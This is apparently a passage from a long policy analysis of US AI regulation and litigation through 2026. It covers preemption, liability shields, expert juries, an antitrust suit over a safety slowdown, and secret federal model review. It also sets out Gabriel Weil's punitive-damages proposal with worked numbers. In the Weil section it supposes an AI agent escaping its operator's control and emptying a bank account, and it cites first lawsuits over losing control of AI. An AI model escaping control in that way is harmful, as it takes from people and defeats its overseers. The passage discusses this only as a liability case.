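| Federal law overriding state AI laws | Rejected in 2025, new drafts in 2026 | Helped defeat it |
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against one company; a judge refused to block Minnesota's | No direct part |
| Liability shields | Proposals only | No direct part, and it makes them harder to pass |
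| Arbitration clauses | In use | None, though it makes them more valuable |
| Confidential settlements | In use | Probably a partial cause |
| Expert juries | A proposal | None |
| Antitrust suit over slowing AI | Filed in September 2026 | Critics cite distrust of the companies |
| Unpublished federal review of new models | In use | None visible |

### Congress refuses, and the White House goes to court

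In spring 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two White House technology advisers supported it. Lawmakers later tied it to federal funding, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025) reports. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

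The Republicans who opposed the ban argued that it would let deepfakes (realistic fake videos) spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Many voters share the first two concerns, so hostility to AI gave those senators popular reasons to refuse. The argument about states' rights has little to do with AI. Governors of both parties had criticized the ban for weeks, and governors rarely welcome losing power to Washington on any subject. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits the ban's defeat to its members and others who called their senators, but a campaign group has an interest in saying so.

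The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Senator Blackburn had been ready to accept a compromise the day before the vote, and once it collapsed, senators had little to gain by supporting a measure that was going to fail. Some opponents were also open to a national law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said the vote would let senators work together on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

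Republicans circulated similar language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and again it did not pass. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. In the memo setting it up, the Justice Department complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that burdens start-ups in particular. That argument would apply equally to state laws that did not come from public hostility to AI.

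The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws, but to leave alone state rules on child safety and most state rules on data centers. Those are the two subjects on which voters and legislators have been most active. The White House seems more likely to have exempted them to avoid a fight than on principle.

The order singled out only one state AI law, Colorado's, which requires companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring doesn't discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. The department objects that the law exempts AI used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The anger in this case was at Colorado's politics rather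 than at AI. An assistant attorney general accused such laws of infecting products with "woke DEI ideology", as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Although no court had ruled the law invalid, Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

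Minnesota has had more success with its ban on "nudification", software that makes realistic nude images of real people. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that it restricts free speech, and the Justice Department supported the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state. But the decision did not depend on the free speech question, so a company that sued promptly might fare better. xAI has appealed.

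Bills in Congress now offer something in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, though Trahan had helped write it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

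A Senate draft would go further in both federal enforcement and the preemption of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the draft and had not published a text.

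### Shields against lawsuits

A liability shield works differently from preemption. It protects developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The best-known example is the shield Congress gave vaccine makers in 1986 in return for a compensation fund.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would give AI developers narrow protection from liability. It would cover mistakes a developer's product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model works and where it fails. Reckless developers would get no protection. The bill has not become law.

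Ana Ruiz's suit against Pellam would survive that bill, because she asked the chatbot about her medicines herself. If her doctor had asked the same question and passed on the answer, Pellam would probably be protected and she would have to sue the doctor, who might have had no way to know that the answer was wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI supported a broader bill in Illinois, SB 3444, which would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Illinois instead enacted SB 315 that summer, a frontier law that requires audits. In March 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a rule could apply to suits like those over the Tumbler Ridge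 shooting.

Supporters of these shields ask for predictable rules and say little about hostile juries. Their one good argument about safety is that publishing a bad test result gives plaintiffs evidence, so fear of lawsuits can discourage testing and candor. A shield conditioned on disclosure would reduce that fear, but it would reward a company for publishing a risk whether or not the company did anything about it. For example, a document admitting that the chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers about medicines would not help Ruiz.

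Advocates themselves can also bargain away the right to sue, as Common Sense Media did when it merged its chatbot initiative with OpenAI's. The two sides left that right out of the merged initiative, so neither had to persuade voters to excuse AI companies.

### Disputes that never reach ordinary jurors

Companies can use arbitration clauses without any new law, and arbitrators usually work faster and more cheaply than courts, though out of public view. Hostility to AI makes these clauses more valuable, because a company gains more from avoiding jurors who dislike it, but businesses were writing them into consumer contracts long before chatbots existed.

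Arbitration clauses do not always keep claims out of court. *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, Microsoft said they were dodging the arbitration clause in ChatGPT's terms. The judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim anyway, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI might succeed where Microsoft failed, because Microsoft was relying on another company's contract. Arbitration clauses are weakest against people who never used the product, and the families in Tumbler Ridge did not accept any terms by sending their children to school.

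Hostility probably contributes most directly to confidential settlements. A defendant that pays extra to avoid angry jurors can also pay for silence. Character Technologies and Google settled Megan Garcia's case on secret terms, whereas the terms of the Breathitt County settlement became public because Kentucky's open records laws cover school districts. Secrecy can suit a grieving family too, and a settlement pays them years earlier than they would be paid after an appeal. But other users learn less about what went wrong, and lawmakers lose the evidence a trial would have produced.

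Expert juries would shut out the ordinary public in a different way. Kevin Frazier's argument for them in The Regulatory Review starts from a footnote in a 1970 Supreme Court decision, which mentions "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". A federal appeals court built on it in 1980, reasoning that due process guarantees a decision-maker who understands the evidence. The court named three signs that a case is too complex for a jury:

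- the size of the suit, including the length of the trial and the number of issues
- the difficulty of the legal and factual concepts, often measured by the amount of expert testimony
- how hard it is to separate the disputed issues from one another

Frazier thinks generative AI cases are likely to meet all three. Even specialists disagree about why models "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. Expert juries also have some precedent in the United States. New York and South Carolina used special juries in commercial cases into the nineteenth century, and a 1987 Delaware statute still lets judges order one in a complex civil case if a party asks.

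The argument has a gap, because the 1980 ruling would let a judge refuse a jury but does not entitle anyone to a jury of specialists. Without a jury, the judge normally decides the case alone. Many chatbot suits are also in state courts, where the Seventh Amendment and its possible exception don't apply.

Cases also vary in complexity. A dispute over how a company trained a model might baffle most people, but Ruiz's case depends on one conversation, two medicines and whether the chatbot performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Specialists are the wrong people to judge what an ordinary consumer would expect, because they know too much about how chatbots fail. Courts would also struggle to find AI experts with no ties to the industry.

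A company with an image problem could ask for experts on the ground of complexity, whatever its real reason.

### An antitrust suit over slowing down

Antitrust law could stop AI companies from cooperating to slow AI development for the sake of safety, which they might otherwise do. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging such cooperation across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded favorably the same day.

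Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that rivals break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, when they agree to improve their products more slowly, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. In the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they seek an injunction, a jury trial and triple damages.

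The plaintiffs based their case on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and going ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

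The plaintiffs also don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies control its safety through private agreements. He is using distrust of AI companies, and even fear of extinction, against a plan to slow AI down.

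The potential damages are large. Suppose a jury decided that a slowdown had cut the value of a $20 monthly subscription by $1. Tripled damages would come to $36 a year per subscriber, or $360 million a year for ten million subscribers. By comparison, a developer that ignores its own safety framework risks at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

Still, the companies might do well before a jury. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and jurors who agree might not want to punish companies for slowing it. The companies can also argue that public statements of agreement are not a binding deal. In any case, a voluntary slowdown is not safety enforcement, because a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

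Distrust is clearer in the argument over an antitrust waiver for AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

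There are good reasons to refuse an antitrust exemption that don't depend on disliking the companies. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, and one expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

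Most of the experts would welcome guidance instead, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. But a letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop private subscribers from suing. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than acting on an agreement among themselves.

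### Federal power that few people can see

The federal government took its strongest action against frontier models without a jury, a vote or a new statute. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable.

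The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from the rest, and it withdrew the models for everyone until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, and it got approval for a wide launch on July 8.

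Public hostility does not seem to have caused any of this. Mythos had alarmed officials because it was so good at hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests another motive, retaliation for Anthropic's insistence on limits to military use of its models. Both motives could have played a part, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

Critics on the left and right call the arrangement licensing in all but name, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who may read it. A watchdog group has sued for records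 of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that if the framework covers models above a certain amount of computing power, a developer could stay just below that threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with extra training that takes little computing power.

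The legal basis looks weak. The order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and an article in Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export control law is also a poor fit, partly because foreigners had only potential access to answers the model had not yet written. But judges can't rule until someone sues. The controls on Anthropic lasted 19 days, less time than most lawsuits need to reach a first hearing, and a company waiting for approval of its next model has a reason not to sue.

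Secrecy could also weaken other kinds of enforcement. If the government had cleared Pellam's chatbot, Pellam would want to tell the jurors in Ruiz's case. Ruiz's lawyers could not show how little the clearance meant without knowing what the government had tested. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

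### Why shields are hard to pass, and how one might

Hostility to AI has kept enforcement routes open mainly where politicians have to vote in public, because protecting AI companies is hard to defend when so many Americans want them held legally liable for harm. The White House's exemptions for child safety and data centers fit this pattern. Hostility has had much less effect on the Justice Department's lawsuits, the export controls and the fine print of user agreements, because nobody votes on them.

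State pride, rivalry between the parties and union lobbying also helped to defeat preemption, and hostility to AI doesn't explain all of that. The Senate's 99 votes against preemption would be better evidence if the senators had been choosing between preemption and a serious federal law, but they were choosing between state rules and almost no rules.

The Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous models, but it would also displace state law. Far more Americans want the federal government to lead on regulating AI than want the states to, and someone angry at AI companies could easily support such a bill without noticing that it displaced state law. Hostility helped to defeat a bare moratorium, but it could help to pass preemption as part of a tougher-sounding package.

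Something similar happened with cigarettes. The 1969 labeling law barred any state "requirement" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising, and the Supreme Court read the word as covering some jury verdicts, so a law meant to protect smokers ended many of their claims. The Senate draft would go much further than a warning label by creating a duty and a power to stop a release. But it concerns catastrophic risks, and Ruiz lost her kidneys because of an ordinary wrong answer. If the final text barred state "requirements" for AI models in general, it could end her right to sue Pellam while doing nothing about the kind of harm she suffered.

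## Does enforcement driven by anger make AI safer?

Keeping courts and ballots open to people like Ana Ruiz makes AI safer only if the threat of liability changes what companies do, an effect economists call deterrence. A company that cares only about money takes a precaution when it costs less than the liability it avoids. So the size of a penalty matters less than how much a company can reduce it by being careful.

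Suppose Pellam's chatbot has a 10 percent chance each year of an error that causes $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut the chance to 5 percent. That would prevent $5 million of harm a year on average, so Pellam ought to buy it. If Pellam considers only its own interests, its decision depends on how jurors would rule.

| What happens to the company | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving | Worth $3 million? |
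|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors never find liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Jurors punish only companies without the safeguard | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | Yes |
| Jurors always find liability | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Jurors find liability half the time, whatever the company did | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| The state fines every AI company $10 million a year, harm or no harm | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | No |

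Anger makes AI safer if it leads jurors who never blamed AI companies to blame them every time, because the safeguard, once worthless to the companies, becomes worth buying. But if jurors used to excuse careful companies and anger leads them to punish every company, it halves the reward for being careful.

Jurors don't have to be very good at judging conduct for the safeguard to save Pellam more than it would if they always found liability. They have to tell a careful company from a careless one more than two-thirds of the time. If they do so three times out of four, the safeguard saves $6.25 million.

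Anger can also raise the size of awards. If jurors find liability only half the time but double the damages when they do, the safeguard again saves $5 million. Larger awards can therefore make up for missing lawsuits, since many injured people never sue or never learn that a chatbot caused their injury.

Real jurors seem to react partly to a company's conduct and partly to the technology itself. Kaley's jurors at least distinguished between Meta and YouTube. Mock jurors judged the same data-gathering to be worse when AI had done it. They were reacting to the technology, and no safeguard would have spared that company.

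### Will companies stop looking for problems?

The example assumes that Pellam knows the odds of an error, which it can only learn by studying its own product. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand every study it writes down. According to *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a single email warning of a risk can make a company much more cautious, because a court may later hold it liable for ignoring the warning. But the post also describes how many companies avoid discussing risks in writing for this reason.

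Meta is the best-documented example. Facebook hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that the company began clamping down on its research teams after an employee, Frances Haugen, became a whistleblower. Researchers' findings later helped the plaintiffs in the 2026 trials.

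In D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" research on teenagers. The District had sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta later tried to take back four documents it had handed over, saying they revealed confidential legal advice. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to cut passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages.

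Courts normally protect conversations between lawyers and clients, unless the client is using the advice to commit a crime or fraud or, in some courts, other serious misconduct. Judge Williams applied that exception to Meta, but she found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had done this. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

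Courts have not settled how far the exception reaches. The District's highest court declined to overturn the order in July 2026 because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged reversal. A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge had refused to apply the exception to similar messages, in which Meta's lawyers urged an employee to alter a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

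Fear of lawsuits can't explain everything Meta did, because a company can also bury bad findings to protect its reputation. In 2020, before the current wave of suits, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. School districts allege that Meta ended the study, Project Mercury, after it found causal evidence of harm to users' mental health, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

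Hostile jurors further discourage companies from studying their products' dangers if they treat a study as an admission of guilt. If Pellam tests its medical answers, finds errors and fixes them, and jurors still punish it for having known about them, it would have been better off not testing. If jurors punish only companies that found a danger and ignored it, a company that intends to act on its findings has little reason to avoid research.

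There is no clear public evidence that an AI company has cut safety research because of lawsuits. Vanian writes that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in studying AI's effects on users and told their researchers to publish, and that both must now consider whether to keep funding such work or suppress it. Plaintiffs and prosecutors want the material. Florida prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting and subpoenaed its internal policies and training materials on users' threats, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

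Testimony can be as damaging as documents. *Under Threat of Perjury...* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in Musk's suit against the company that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. An executive who reads that might insist on the safety review next time, or keep fewer people informed.

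AI companies may keep fewer records than they should, though the evidence comes from their opponents in lawsuits. OpenAI accused Musk's xAI of directing staff to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). The New York Times and other publishers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Neither dispute concerns safety research, but deleted messages could include safety warnings.

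Lawsuits also give companies a reason to do more research. National Law Review advises AI companies that their design and safety investments are now part of their position in litigation, and that "we couldn't have known" will no longer work as a defense. A company that never tested would look careless to most jurors.

### Protecting people who report problems

American law already protects some kinds of candor. In federal court, plaintiffs can't use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent or the product defective. They also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate with investigators. An AI law could treat reports to a safety agency the same way. Lawyers could still obtain the underlying test results, so that Ruiz would keep the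 evidence she most needs.

Employees need protection too. In May 2024, news broke that departing OpenAI staff were being pressed to sign agreements never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then called for a "right to warn", because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and much dangerous AI development is legal (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). California's SB 53 now protects some of these reports.

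Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged independent testing. It proposes a legal safe harbor for testers who act in good faith. This would help them find dangers that a company had decided not to look for because it feared jurors.

### Gabriel Weil's case for punitive damages

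Ordinary deterrence breaks down when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Dangerous AI resembles pollution in that the people who create the risk don't bear most of the harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. A developer that considers only the damages it might have to pay will therefore ignore most of the danger.

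Weil proposes that courts award damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that people can still sue over, the court would add punitive damages if the same failure could have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $1 million for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe, but a bankrupt developer would pay little of the trillion. Awarding $1 billion in punitive damages if the accident happens would make up for that unpaid liability, because a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million.

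That award is ten times the compensation, just above the single-digit ratio that *State Farm* treats as the usual limit. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the award would have to be a hundred times the compensation. The Supreme Court won't let jurors punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and it would probably also resist punishment for harm that hasn't happened to anyone.

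Weil's summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists these limits on punitive damages as one of two main gaps in current law. The other is that plaintiffs usually have to prove negligence. Weil would replace that requirement with strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. This has the same effect as the jurors in the example who always find liability. It also means jurors don't have to judge whether a safeguard was adequate, which is hard when engineers themselves disagree.

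One objection is that companies would learn to prevent small accidents but not large ones. A filter that stopped a model from causing minor, visible damage would save its developer a large sum in punitive damages but might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil accepts this in his replies to comments on the post. He proposes setting punitive damages according to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer would then owe large punitive damages if its AI agent escaped its operator's control and emptied a bank account, but almost none for the wrong answer that injured Ruiz.

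The proposal fits badly with anger here. Jurors would feel far more for Ruiz than for the bank's customer. They would also need experts to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that didn't happen, but nobody has a good way to do that, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Weil's formula could work if applied by a judge or a legislature that fixed the multiples in advance. Hostility to AI might help to pass such a law, which matters because Weil says many objections to his ideas concern their political prospects.

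### Can courts carry that much weight?

The AI policy writers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others. His critics have the stronger case on some practical points.

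Companies that can't pay full damages are the most serious problem. Suppose Pellam had only $50 million to lose. If jurors always found liability, the safeguard would save Pellam $2.5 million a year instead of $5 million, and Pellam would no longer buy it. If jurors punished only companies without the safeguard, it would save Pellam $5 million a year, and Pellam would still buy it. Whether jurors consider a company's conduct therefore matters even more for small developers than for large ones.

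Delay has a similar effect. The District of Columbia's suit was still in discovery two years after it began, and the Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. To a company that expects a 15 percent yearly return, $100 million due in six years is worth about $43 million today. Unless courts add interest, a six-year delay therefore cuts every saving in the example by more than half. The executives responsible may also have left by then.

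Erratic verdicts are a smaller problem than they seem. They can average out for a large company that faces hundreds of claims, so long as careful companies do better overall, but an unlucky first verdict could put a small company out of business.

AI companies now face the first lawsuits over losing control of AI, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). These suits may show whether courts are ready for cases like those Weil has in mind.

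### What insurers do with the risk

Weil's plan includes insurance, which could solve the problem of companies that can't pay. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A start-up with little money but a very capable model would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it.

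Insurance also weakens deterrence unless the premium depends on conduct. If Pellam pays a flat $10 million a year for full coverage, installing the safeguard saves it no money. If the insurer takes $5 million off the premium for companies that install it, Pellam buys it. The discount then gives Pellam the incentive a jury verdict is meant to give, but before anyone gets hurt. To offer that discount, the insurer needs data on how much the safeguard reduces accidents, and such data hardly exist for AI.

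Many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company worth a trillion dollars can cover its own losses, and without insurance it bears more of the consequences of its choices. A small firm may have to close or, worse for its victims, carry on uninsured.

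Angry jurors push up insurance premiums for everyone. Merrell Dow paid high premiums to insure Bendectin, although the drug was safe. An insurer that can't tell careful AI companies from careless ones will charge them all for the verdicts it fears, which has the same effect as the flat fine in the example. Punitive damages are a partial exception, because some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against them. In those states, a jury that wants to punish a company can be fairly sure that the company, rather than an insurer, pays.

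### Does anger fall on the least careful companies?

Lawsuits mostly follow injuries. Futurism reported that by spring 2026, the consumer safety and wrongful death suits were against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. All three offer chatbots to the general public, and OpenAI's has the most users, so OpenAI would face the most suits even if every company were equally careful.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

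More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, and they agree on little else. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organizers' charges, including that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

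The lobbying charge has some recent history. In October, someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it wants, and that the terms in this draft were poor.

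Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement point by point. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has tried "to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that earlier that autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down. The organizers say Anthropic weakened that policy, so citing it doesn't answer them.

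The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic's reply concerns its safeguards. But Anthropic could take more care with each model than its rivals do and still be the most dangerous company, if its models are the most capable. A safeguard that halves a very large risk can leave more risk than a rival's careless work on a weaker model creates.

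But the organizers write that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing, and that Anthropic stands out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They don't argue that it is less careful than its competitors. They are angry about hypocrisy, a complaint that a competitor would not have faced if it had made no safety promises. The complaint is fair if the safety claims helped Anthropic recruit staff and raise money.

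Anthropic draws hostility from people who think it too cautious as well as from people who think it reckless. In its filing for the stock offering, it warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The export controls that took its models off the market in June may have been an example.

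The statement did not visibly hurt the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. The signatories could still influence what other companies promise. Critics and jurors give safety pledges some force when they punish a company for breaking one, but if they go after whichever company talks most about safety, rivals will learn to talk about it less.
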